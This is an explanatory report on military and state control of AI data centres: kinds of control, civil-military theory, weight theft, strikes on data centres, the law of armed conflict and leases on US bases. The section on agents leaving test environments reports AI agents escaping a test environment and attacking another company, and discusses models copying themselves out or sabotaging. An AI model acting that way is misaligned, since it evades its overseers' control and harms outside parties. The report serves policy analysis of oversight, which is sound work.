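# Military Control of AI Data Centres and the Oversight of Those Who Run Them

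## What does it mean to put AI computing under military control?

Military control of AI computing is the power of a state's armed forces over the data centres where companies and governments build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It can be slight, as when an army leases land to a developer and guards the road, or close to total, as when officers decide which models the machines produce. The United States has begun to lease land on its military bases for data centres. Some writers would go much further and place the most powerful AI projects under state or military command. People call both arrangements "military control", so it helps to know what a data centre does and which powers a military could hold over it.

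### What an AI data centre contains

An AI data centre is a large building, or a campus of them, full of racks of servers. Most of its value is in specialised chips, usually graphics processing units, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Fast network links join the chips so that thousands of them can work on one problem. The site also has storage, cooling equipment, transformers and backup generators. Engineers call the processing power of a data centre "compute".

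AI developers use computing power mainly to train models and to run them. In training, they feed a model large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust its internal numbers, step by step, until its outputs improve. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, can occupy many thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. The result is a file of adjusted numbers, called the model weights. Running the model, or inference, means loading a copy of that file onto chips and sending it requests. A single copy needs a tiny fraction of the hardware used in training, and copies in different cities can serve users independently. The two uses overlap somewhat, because developers also retrain finished models on smaller sets of data to fit them to a task. Someone who can halt a training run can prevent a model from being created, but shutting the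 building after training removes only the copies inside it.

Weights are worth guarding because they are the finished product and are stored as a file. A model with 120 billion parameters (the learned numbers), stored at two bytes each, takes up 240 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it, can remove the developer's safety training, and can keep it indefinitely. Chips, by contrast, are expensive, scarce and heavy, and nobody can copy them over a network. A thief with stolen weights still needs chips to use the model at scale.

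A fence therefore protects chips fairly well but does very little to protect weights. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense runs its own Defense Integrated Data Center, which brought together more than a thousand systems from the three services and the ministry. North Korean hackers broke into it in 2016 and took about 235 gigabytes of classified files, according to *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025). The centre does general defence computing and the files were not model weights, but they amounted to about as much data as the 120-billion-parameter model above.

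### Seven kinds of control

A military can hold any of the following powers over a data centre without holding the rest.

- Ownership of the land. The landowner sets the terms of the lease: what the tenant may build, for how long, and who keeps the buildings at the end.
- Physical guarding. The guard force decides who and what passes the gate, and defends the site against attack.
- Vetting of staff. The vetting authority decides whom the operator may employ in sensitive posts.
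- Approval of networks for classified work. A government official certifies that a system is safe enough to hold secrets, and can withdraw the certificate.
- A claim on part of the capacity. The holder may use a stated share of the chips, or may go to the front of the queue in an emergency.
- Day-to-day command. The commander assigns staff, schedules jobs and turns machines on and off.
- The right to decide what is trained or released. The holder chooses which models to build, from what data and for what purpose, and who may use them afterwards.

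In a hypothetical case, an army leases 300 hectares of a base, Camp Harrow, to a developer for fifty years. The developer builds ten halls with 10,000 chips in each, and an AI company rents all ten. Soldiers patrol the outer fence and check passes at the gate. One hall has a separate network that the army has approved for secret work. Everyone who enters that hall needs a security clearance, and the contract reserves the hall's chips for the army. In the other nine halls, the company hires whom it likes, runs the machines and trains whatever models it chooses.

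The army owns the land where the 100,000 chips are housed and can use a tenth of them. It can turn away a lorry or a technician. It also has some leverage because the company would lose a contract if the army withdrew its approval of the secret network. But no officer has the right to stop a training run in hall six, or even to know that one is under way. If the base commander closed the gate in an emergency, the run would probably continue for some time, because engineers do much of their work remotely. Unless the lease or some other law forbids it, the company could send the finished weights abroad the same day.

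Now suppose the company owns a building in a city, guards it with private staff and has no military tenant or landlord, so the site would not appear on a map of military land. A new law forbids the company to start a large training run or release a model without a general's signature. The army has given up all five powers it held at Camp Harrow, but it now has the final say over what the company builds.

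Existing defence computing mixes the powers too. Rough, a cloud engineer, notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google host national security work for the US defence department, some of it under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. The department buys capacity, and the companies own and run the machines. Rough objects that this makes important military functions depend on commercial service agreements, and he wants the government to write procedures for emergency nationalisation. He cites no case in which a company let the department down, so his argument rests more on the risk of failure than on past failures. But he does identify a real limit, since a claim on capacity is only as strong as the contract or law behind it.

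### Clearances and impact levels

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The United States has three levels, defined by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage for confidential, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. Access to especially sensitive programmes is limited to a shorter list of people. Clearance holders must also need the information for their job. These rules apply to overseers too, so an inspector without the right clearance may be unable to see what a classified hall is doing, whatever powers her office gives her. Vetting for a clearance aims to reduce insider risk, the danger that someone with authorised access does harm. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, stress that the official US definition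 includes harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". They argue that an AI model with access to secret files fits this definition as well as an employee does, although most of the rules refer only to people. Much of their evidence of models leaking or sabotaging comes from controlled tests, and they concede that such behaviour may not carry over into use, but the gap in the rules exists whether or not it does.

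The US defence department assigns cloud services an impact level based on the sensitivity of the data they hold. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, level 4 for controlled but unclassified information, level 5 for unclassified information that needs stronger protection, and level 6 for information classified up to secret. (The department merged levels 1 and 3 into their neighbours.) Higher levels require stricter separation from the public internet and other customers, and at level 6 the people who run the system need security clearances. Officials also loosely use "level 7" for networks classified above secret. By June 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, the department had AI models on level 6 and level 7 networks. It also allowed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to work with its most sensitive unclassified data at level 5. These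 approvals cover where a model runs and what data it may handle, but give the department no say over how the company trained it.

### Who controls the military

In a democracy, elected or appointed civilians, not officers, decide what the armed forces do, including how they use any powers they hold over a data centre. The political scientist Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn set out this principle in a 2021 article that the National Defense University reprints in its course readings. They observe that the US Constitution's division of powers puts civilian officials at the top of the chain of command, the line along which military orders pass, although the document does not use the words "civilian control". Officers are "the agents, not the principals". Civilians hold authority because voters can choose and remove politicians, and the article says these civilians have "a right to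 be wrong", meaning that they keep their authority even when they make bad decisions.

Civilian control of the military can fail without a coup. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, reports three conditions on which scholars largely agree: civilians must have the institutions and authority to issue orders, they must be free of undue influence when framing them, and the military must obey. Kohn (1997) applies a similar test to mature democracies: whether civilians really have the upper hand in making military policy. Military control of AI computing would make the second condition harder to meet. If officers draw up three AI training plans and leave out a fourth, the minister who picks among the three makes the final decision, but the officers may have made the more important one.

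"Civilian" also covers people who disagree with one another. *Civil-Military Relations*, an older encyclopedia entry, warns that writers tend to present their own view as the civilian one, when two civilian groups may differ more from each other than either does from the military. In *The Officer and Society*, Swain and Pierce (2017) explain that all three branches of the United States government have some control over the armed forces. The president directs the use of force, while Congress decides the size, equipment and organisation of the services. Samuel Huntington, the political scientist whose work still frames the subject, argued in *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (republished in 2012) that the framers had provided for an eighteenth-century form of civilian control, and that their provisions obstruct the twentieth-century form. Later research by Deborah Avant, which Blankshain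 summarises, gives him some support. Avant found that divisions among civilians can make a military less responsive to them.

Huntington gave his best-known answer in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called objective control, civilians decide policy and grand strategy, while officers run operations and tactics with little interference and stay out of politics in return. He argued that this autonomy makes officers more professional, and that professional officers obey civilians. The Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* quotes his description of such a corps as "ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group which secures legitimate authority". Subjective control, which Huntington thought much worse, increases one civilian group's power over the military and makes officers share that group's outlook. A party, a class or one branch of government then has the army on its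 side, and its rivals have reason to fear both the group and the army.

Objective control depends on a border between policy and operations, which would be hard to locate in a data centre. Deciding whether to build a model that can plan cyber attacks looks like policy and scheduling jobs on the chips looks like operations, but deciding how much testing a model needs before soldiers use it could be either. Feaver and Kohn report that civilian leaders recognise no fixed border and draw it where they please, while many officers learn Huntington's version as the normal one. Eliot Cohen studied wartime leaders, including Lincoln and Churchill, who crossed the border by involving themselves in operations and got better results. As Blankshain notes, Cohen chose his cases for their success, so they show only that such involvement does not always do harm.

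Feaver doubted that professional ethics could be relied on so heavily. *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996) describes the difficulty of having armed forces strong enough to do anything civilians ask and obedient enough to do only what civilians authorise. Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats this as a principal-agent problem, a familiar idea from economics in which an employer (the principal) cannot constantly watch an employee (the agent). Civilians choose how closely to monitor the military, and officers then decide whether to "work", which means doing what the civilians want, or to "shirk". An officer who works hard towards a goal that the civilians did not set is also shirking. The choice depends on how far the two sides' preferences differ, how likely civilians are to notice shirking and how likely they are to punish it.

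A simplified version fits on one line. An officer who cares only about consequences shirks when

gain from shirking > chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × cost of the punishment.

If civilians notice half of all cases and punish one in five of those, the officer has a one-in-ten chance of being punished. Even perfect monitoring would raise that only to one in five, which is why it matters that Feaver dropped the economic theory's assumption that punishment is automatic. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* applies the idea to the 1990s, when a popular general, Colin Powell, held a newly strengthened post as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and President Clinton was in a poor position to punish anyone. That episode fits the model, but a single example chosen after the fact cannot confirm it.

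This account still includes honour, as one of the things officers want, and it also covers expertise and its abuses. *Agency Theory*, an article from the South African organisation ACCORD, compares the minister to a car owner who has to ask the mechanic what needs repair. It rejects Feaver's own doubt that the theory suits countries where coups are a real danger. Another objection is that supervision can harm planning. Risa Brooks, whose work Blankshain discusses, found that heavy civilian supervision before the 2003 Iraq war cut short the exchange of views that good planning depends on.

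A privately run data centre adds another step in the delegation. Voters delegate to a government, which delegates to an army. At Camp Harrow, the army in turn relies on a company whose engineers know far more than any officer about what the chips are doing, so the minister is asking one group of specialists to report on another.

### Control, oversight and accountability

In this report, control is the power to give orders that others must obey. Oversight is the power to watch what others do and, where the law allows, to stop it. Accountability is the duty to answer afterwards to someone who can impose consequences.

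Feaver and Kohn distinguish quite sharply between control and oversight in the United States. The president and the secretary of defense are the only civilians who may properly give the military an order. Other civilians may ask for information and for a view of military affairs if the president or the secretary has given them that task. Officers do not always welcome such requests, and Feaver and Kohn give their usual complaint as "I believe in civilian control, but you are the wrong civilian."

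Suppose the army takes over all ten halls at Camp Harrow. The colonel who orders a training run has control. A civilian inspector who reads the logs and can halt the run has oversight, but she cannot order a different run in its place. A legislative committee that questions the colonel a year later is part of accountability, as is a court or a minister who can dismiss him. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, the inspector may see everything but be unable to halt a run, or the minister may be able to dismiss the colonel even though nobody kept logs of his runs.

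Dismissal is the familiar way to hold senior officers accountable. President Truman removed General Douglas MacArthur, and President Obama asked for General Stanley McChrystal's resignation after *Rolling Stone* described a command that openly disparaged civilian leaders. McChrystal's staff had given the magazine's journalist access. At a classified data centre, such information would have to come from people who already hold clearances or from the operator's records.

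## Why would a government put AI data centres under military protection or command?

The case for involving the armed forces in AI computing rests on four dangers. An enemy may bomb the data centres, or a spy may steal the model weights. Armies depend on machines that companies own and can switch off. AI agents have begun to escape their developers' test environments. These dangers differ in how strong the evidence for them is and in how much military power over a site they would justify.

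### Physical attack

Iran carried out the first documented military attack on commercial data centres on 1 March 2026, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day before, and Iran was firing drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American forces. Its drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. US and Israeli forces then reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. SMEX, a digital rights group, relays reports that one of them had links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

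AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage, as Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge*. The company designs its services to survive accidents. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", each with one or more data centres. The zones are some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of each other. If one building fails, others in its zone take over, and if a whole zone fails, customers who have spread their systems across zones can keep running in the others. This works well for a fire or a power cut, which seldom affects two zones at once. But the drones knocked out two of the UAE's three zones on the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, and people there lost access to banking, payment and food-delivery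 apps.

AWS's Bahrain region lost one zone in March and another in April, and the second loss took the whole region offline. In September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports. Most customers had already moved their systems elsewhere, so the permanent loss fell on the rest.

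Like most operators, AWS protects its data centres with fences, cameras and security guards, none of which can stop a drone. The UAE has been looking for defences that can. It had planned a single 26-square-kilometre AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a 5-gigawatt power supply, but four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it will now probably become a network of data centres around the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* adds that officials are also considering interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete, and may put facilities that handle military information underground or inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned. The original site is near Al Dhafra Air Base,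 which hosts US troops and which Iran has attacked, so having soldiers nearby brings danger as well as protection.

Copies of a finished model can run in many cities, but spreading a large training run's chips across distant sites slows the work, so training campuses will probably stay big and hard to hide. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, call data centres "key terrain" that commanders must plan to defend. They note that an attack also damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai a month after the first strikes, and that Iran then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets.

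The risks to data centres in the Gulf do not apply equally in the United States, however. Vogt and Kollars accept that sites deep inside the United States or China have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks, so sabotage and hacking are the likelier dangers there. Governments also have a civilian option. The United Kingdom and the United States have both formally designated data centres as critical infrastructure, which does not place them under military command (Leeds Beckett University, 2026).

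### Theft of model weights

Most people who discuss the theft of model weights use a scale from the American research organisation RAND. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery, armed break-in and "military takeover". RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class, at which a system could probably keep those attackers out.

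| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only; guards at the data centre; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
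| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use; eight independent layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Part of the difficulty is technical. RAND did not believe that products already on the market could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Companies have to connect their models to the internet to sell them, and the hardware that might let customers use a model while its weights stay sealed off still needed development.

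A state agency planning an attack may also know of many software flaws that the makers have never discovered, and its methods may be years ahead of public knowledge. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that plans only against published attacks is therefore poorly prepared for these, and governments have much of the information it lacks. SL5 also calls for protection equivalent to that of top secret information with extra access controls, and governments run that system.

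RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, even a military site would be less secure than its supporters expect. RAND also warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets, which is a concern for anyone who wants the state to guard the weights.

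The companies are probably some way below the top security level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at roughly SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved programs run on some systems and limits how much data can flow out. This rating is one writer's judgement, not an audit, and SL3 may be generous. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to cover suppliers as well as staff.

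Work on SL5 has progressed further in planning than in practice. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for data centres, and IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national sprint to reach it.

Securing weights against theft can conflict with protecting them from bombs. RAND wants companies to keep all copies in a small number of closely watched systems, whereas the UAE wants many sites so that it can withstand losing a few. A later RAND report covers another target for theft, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories and are far harder to contain than weights, partly because soldiers cannot stop an engineer from leaving with what she knows.

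### Computing that the armed forces do not own

Rough's warning about commercial service agreements did not include an example of a supplier failing an army, but Israel provides one. In the autumn of 2025 Microsoft, an American company, cut off Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, from its Azure cloud services. The unit had reportedly used machines in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and run an OpenAI language model, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the March strikes.

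Armies accept this risk because companies have better computers. Buzatu (2026) argues in *Bombing Clouds* that commercial providers can often supply more advanced computing than governments could build for themselves, and supply it sooner. UNIDIR says only commercial providers can currently manage computing on the scale modern operations need. Replacing a supplier can also be slow. The Pentagon planned to keep using Anthropic's models for up to six months after labelling the company a supply chain risk.

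A supplier that can refuse an army, as in the Unit 8200 case, is a nuisance to military commanders, but it is also one of the few outsiders able to object to what the army is doing. If the army commanded the supplier, any objection would have to come from within the chain of command.

An army that owned its data centre could keep running its existing models even if the supplier objected. But it would still depend on a company to train new ones, and within a year or two its existing models might be well behind an enemy's.

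### AI agents that leave their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the next month. Keeping thieves out would not have removed this danger, because it came from the models themselves.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* treats a model as a possible insider threat that might, for example, try to copy itself out of the company's systems. Its main concern is models that companies use only in-house. Some of these have no safety training, and researchers have trained others to misbehave in order to study the results. Some can also reach the systems the company uses to train other models. Outsiders see very little of this work, and a model that a company doesn't intend to release may never get a full evaluation.

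The argument for state control is that somebody without a stake in the result of a risky test should be able to intervene. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. The company that decides whether to stop a test has a reason to carry on for too long, because stopping would set it back and its rivals may not stop.

That is a good argument for outside oversight, but not for military oversight in particular. Soldiers patrolling the fence cannot see network traffic. RAND recommends isolated networks and limits on outgoing data to prevent theft. These measures would probably hinder an escaping agent as well, and a company can install them without military help. The essay itself asks companies to list their internal models, assess the risk of each and commit to stronger security, with technical and financial help from the US government. Speed is perhaps the best argument for a military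 role, because an officer can order machines off at once without going to court, though a legislature could give a civilian inspector the same power. Armed forces also want models that can break into an enemy's networks, so a military command would have to contain the agents it had most reason to build.

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

The main objection to military involvement is that it can make an attack on a data centre lawful. Under the law of armed conflict, every object is either civilian or a military objective, and nobody may deliberately attack a civilian one. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, gives the accepted definition of a military objective. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but the same rules bind them as customary law. An object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions at the time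 of the attack:

- it makes an effective contribution to military action, by its nature, location, purpose or use; and
- its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage.

A data centre can become a lawful military target because of how an army uses it now or intends to use it. Just Security explains that a contract between Amazon and an army is not enough, because the building itself has to serve the army. A site that stores military intelligence or runs AI for military operations makes an effective contribution to military action, but one that holds park rangers' personnel files does not, even if the rangers work for the Army Corps of Engineers. This test is fairly easy to meet, so much depends on whether attacking the site would bring a military advantage that is concrete and not speculative. If a site trained a military model before the war and has since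 gone back to civilian work, the earlier training does not make it a target. If the army has copies of a site's data elsewhere, destroying the site still brings an advantage, though a smaller one.

Attackers must establish beforehand that a target is a military objective and, if they remain in doubt, treat it as civilian. Iranian state television reportedly said that the Revolutionary Guards struck the AWS sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Just Security objects that the law does not allow anyone to bomb a building to find out how it is used. The Intercept (2026) gives the verb as "highlight", which would mean that the Guards were claiming to know the sites' role already. According to Lawfare, Iran said that the US military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. No public evidence confirms this, and US rules normally require contractors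 to keep defence data inside the United States or on the defence department's own premises. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes. Just Security is more cautious. It says the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no present or planned military use, but that the public facts do not allow a final verdict. The cautious view seems right, since neither Amazon nor the armies have said what was on the machines.

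A building that serves both an army and civilians can become a military objective as a whole. The attacker must still take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Governments and lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. The United States and Israel hold that the civilian parts of a building do not count if an attacker could not hit them separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that they do, so an attacker would have to weigh the loss of purely civilian servers, or use a cyber operation instead of a bomb if that would work. Foreseeable indirect harm also counts if it is physical, so the failure of a hospital's systems would count if patients suffered, but a day without online banking would not.

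Suppose a war begins and the army uses its secret hall at Camp Harrow to analyse drone footage. The hall now meets both conditions. If it stands apart and has its own power supply, there is a good case that the other nine halls remain civilian and that the enemy must take account of any damage to them, although lawyers differ about civilian buildings on a military base. If all ten halls are in one building, the enemy may treat the whole building as a target, and on the American and Israeli view it would not have to count damage to the civilian servers inside. Now suppose a general takes command of the site and uses every hall for military models. The enemy may then lawfully destroy 100,000 chips instead of 10,000, and no civilian servers remain to weigh against the attack.

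The defending side must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks, which may mean keeping military computing away from civilian computing. South Korea had a separate military data centre, and civilian services were unaffected when North Korean hackers got into it. Amazon makes portable data centres that the US defence department can use in isolation from other customers. A government that cannot separate the two completely could at least keep hospital and banking systems out of the buildings its army uses. UNIDIR treats it as an open question whether the law requires full physical separation.

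Separating military from civilian computing protects civilians only if the enemy can tell the two apart. Buzatu points out that cloud companies move work between sites according to demand, and that outsiders cannot tell which building is doing what. Military secrecy makes this worse, because if the army will not say which hall at Camp Harrow is secret, an enemy who wants to spare the other nine cannot tell which they are.

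The objection assumes an enemy who cares about the law, but civilian status did not protect AWS from an enemy willing to strike without public proof. The objection is also stronger against mixing military and civilian computing than against military computing itself. An army that moves its work into small data centres of its own makes those sites lawful targets but reduces the danger to everyone else.

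### Guards or command?

Armed forces are better equipped to deal with bombing than with any other danger to a data centre, and they can do so without running anything inside the building. An air defence crew does not need to know what the chips are computing. The crew are themselves lawful targets, which is a reason to station them some distance from the data halls.

Protection against theft affects more of the company's operations. At SL5, the company would accept supervised access for everyone, a very restricted choice of suppliers, and security that takes priority over keeping the service running. A government could require these measures in a contract or licence, and could provide intelligence about attackers and security clearances for staff. The company would still decide which models to build, but would probably build them more slowly.

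An army that fears losing access to computing could cover most emergencies with its own machines or a reserved share of someone else's, and the law of armed conflict favours using its own. If the concern is that AI agents might escape, the useful power is being able to stop a run, which an inspector can do without commanding the site.

Command becomes necessary when a government wants a model that the company is unwilling to build, because inspectors and guards cannot order a company to train one. Of the four dangers, only the army's dependence on companies for new models leads directly to command. In the Unit 8200 case, however, Microsoft withdrew an existing service rather than refusing to build a new one.

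## Who controls the data centres being built on American bases?

Private companies would finance, build and run the AI data centres planned for American military bases, and would sell whatever computing power the armed forces do not take. The armed forces would lease them the land through "enhanced use leases", and the companies would pay rent in cash or in something useful to the base, such as computing power or emergency electricity. At the start of December 2026 neither the Army nor the Air Force appeared to have announced a signed lease for any of these sites, so the terms could still change.

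### The order of July 2025

President Trump started the programme on 23 July 2025 with an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). Most of the order is about faster permits for large data centres and the power plants and transmission lines that feed them. One paragraph directs the secretary of defense to find suitable sites on bases and lease them competitively to "qualifying projects". An AI data centre qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. A project can also qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if any of four cabinet secretaries designates it.

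Under this paragraph, the secretary of defense acts when he considers it "necessary or desirable", and the leases should support the department's "energy, workforce, and mission needs". The order does not reserve any computing power for the armed forces or give them a say in which models a tenant trains. It also created no new power to lease land, because Congress had already given the military departments that power.

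### How an enhanced use lease works

That power is in section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Leases*. It lets the civilian secretary of each military department lease out land that the department does not currently need but has not declared surplus. By default, a lease lasts five years at most, and the secretary can revoke it at any time. The secretary may grant a longer lease, or give up the right to revoke, after finding that this would promote national defence or be in the public interest. Developers have good reason to ask for both, because few lenders would put billions of dollars into a building on a five-year lease that the government could revoke at any time.

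A data-centre project goes through six steps.

1. Call for proposals. The department publishes the available plots and its terms. It must hold a competition unless the secretary finds that the public interest justifies skipping one, as National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) explains.
2. Conditional selection. The department picks a developer, who does not yet have any right to build.
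3. Exclusive negotiation. The department and the developer bargain over the rent and other terms without competitors, and put the main points in a term sheet. The Army gives this job to its Corps of Engineers.
4. Environmental review. A lease of federal land is a federal action, so the National Environmental Policy Act requires the department to study the project's effects first.
5. Lease. The department notifies Congress, if the lease is large enough, and then signs.
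6. Payment. The developer builds the site and pays the rent, which at Fort Bliss and Dugway, the Army's first two sites, would include computing power.

The U.S. Code's *Real property transactions* provision requires the secretary to notify Congress and wait before entering certain deals, including most leases of military land with rent above $750,000 a year. The armed services committees therefore have time to object, but they cannot veto a deal. The rule does not apply to new buildings that a tenant constructs for the military as part of the rent.

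The rent must be at least the fair market value of the lease, as the secretary assesses it. The tenant can pay in kind with repairs, buildings, electricity or "services relating to activities that will occur on the leased property", which probably covers computing power. But the minimum rent depends on the value of the land, which may be tiny compared with the value of the computing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plot of desert would rent for $10 million a year and the data centre on it could sell $1 billion of computing a year. The Army could then accept 1 per cent of the computing as full payment. It could demand more as rent, but it would need a separate contract to buy a large extra share, because the lease cannot commit the department to payments above $500,000 a year.

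### Fort Bliss and Dugway

On 26 March 2026 the Army conditionally selected developers for two sites. It chose Carlyle, an investment firm, for about 1,384 acres (560 hectares) at Fort Bliss, next to El Paso in Texas. It chose CyrusOne, a data-centre company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, for about 1,201 acres (486 hectares) at Dugway Proving Ground, a testing range in Utah. The companies would finance, build, operate, maintain and dismantle the data centres, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The Army expects the Fort Bliss data centre to begin operating in the fiscal year that ends in September 2027, and the Dugway one two years later. Both leases would run for 50 years, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026).

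The Army's announcement described the deal as "not yet final". Two months later Escobar (2026), the member of Congress for El Paso, wrote to the Army secretary that his officials had told her they planned to start the environmental review almost immediately after signing the term sheet and finish it before the end of 2026. On that timetable, the lease could hardly be signed before the last weeks of the year.

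Published figures for the project's size are hard to reconcile. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that El Paso Electric, the local utility, said the Army planned for 3 gigawatts of demand, while Escobar's letter mentions almost 2.5. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* repeats a *Financial Times* estimate of $2 billion for each project. That is very little for a 3-gigawatt AI campus, so the estimate may cover only a first phase.

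The Washington Times (2026) reports that, in return for the land, the Army would receive a "dedicated portion" of each data centre's computing power for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems. The Army has not published how large this portion would be.

### The Air Force sites and the November call

In October 2025 the Air Force offered developers about 3,000 acres at five bases for AI data centres. More than 2,000 of those acres were at Edwards in the California desert. The other bases were Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Arnold in Tennessee, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, with fewer than 300 acres each. A project had to be worth at least $500 million and need 100 megawatts of power, but it did not have to be connected to defence work, according to Freeman (2025), in *Air Force Opens Bases for $500M AI Data Center Bids*. The leases would probably last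 50 years.

The Air Force later added three sites in Alaska: Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station. *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power"), an August 2026 article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that most of the newer projects were still in bidding and assessment, without formal contracts. The National Law Review article describes the results of the 2025 calls as "mixed". Developers worried about lease restrictions, environmental review and base security, and could find comparable private land without those complications.

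In the spring of 2026, the Army also asked for data-centre proposals at Fort Hood in Texas and Fort Bragg in North Carolina, as Task & Purpose reported in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*. Both bases appeared again in a new call on 19 November, which suggests that the earlier request did not produce a deal.

The November call covers nine bases. The other seven are Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, Fort Rucker in Alabama, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Sierra Army Depot in California, Tooele Army Depot in Utah and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state. Proposals are due on 18 January 2027. The available plots are smaller than at Fort Bliss. TechRadar's *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* lists 358 acres at Blue Grass, 385 at Fort Bragg and 903 at Fort Rucker. The initial lease would run for 25 years, half as long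 as at Fort Bliss, although developers may propose renewals.

Every project must include a power plant. The Army would prefer a data centre as well but does not require one. As part of the rent, the developer must be able to power the base within an hour of a grid failure and keep doing so for at least 14 days. The Army does not promise to buy any electricity or computing, so the developer has to find its own customers for both.

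According to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026), the Army's first choice is a hardened, isolated campus that can handle classified work, and its second is large commercial AI data centres. The law firm gives the standard as "Top Secret/Impact Level 6", although level 6 normally stops at secret. A developer could meet these terms by building a data centre suitable for classified work and paying its rent entirely in electricity. The Army would then have no reserved share of the chips and would have to buy capacity like any other customer.

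### Fort Bliss under the seven kinds of control

Fort Bliss and Dugway are further along than the newer sites, and more is known about Fort Bliss. The table applies the seven kinds of control to the Fort Bliss project as it stood in late 2026.

| Kind of control | Who would hold it | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the land | The Army, with Carlyle as tenant for 50 years | The lease terms, including whether the Army can revoke at will |
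| Physical guarding | Not settled in public; the Army controls the gates of the base | Who would guard the buildings, and whether the site would have its own entrance |
| Vetting of staff | Probably Carlyle and its contractors for ordinary work | Whether the Army could reject an employee |
| Approval of networks for classified work | Defence officials, if the site handles secrets | Whether it will, and in which buildings |
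| Claim on capacity | The Army, for a "dedicated portion" | The size of the portion, and any right to more in an emergency |
| Day-to-day command | Carlyle, or an operator that it hires | The operator's name, and any power for an officer to stop work |
| Decisions on training and release | Probably the companies that rent the chips | Who they are, and whether the lease limits what they may do |

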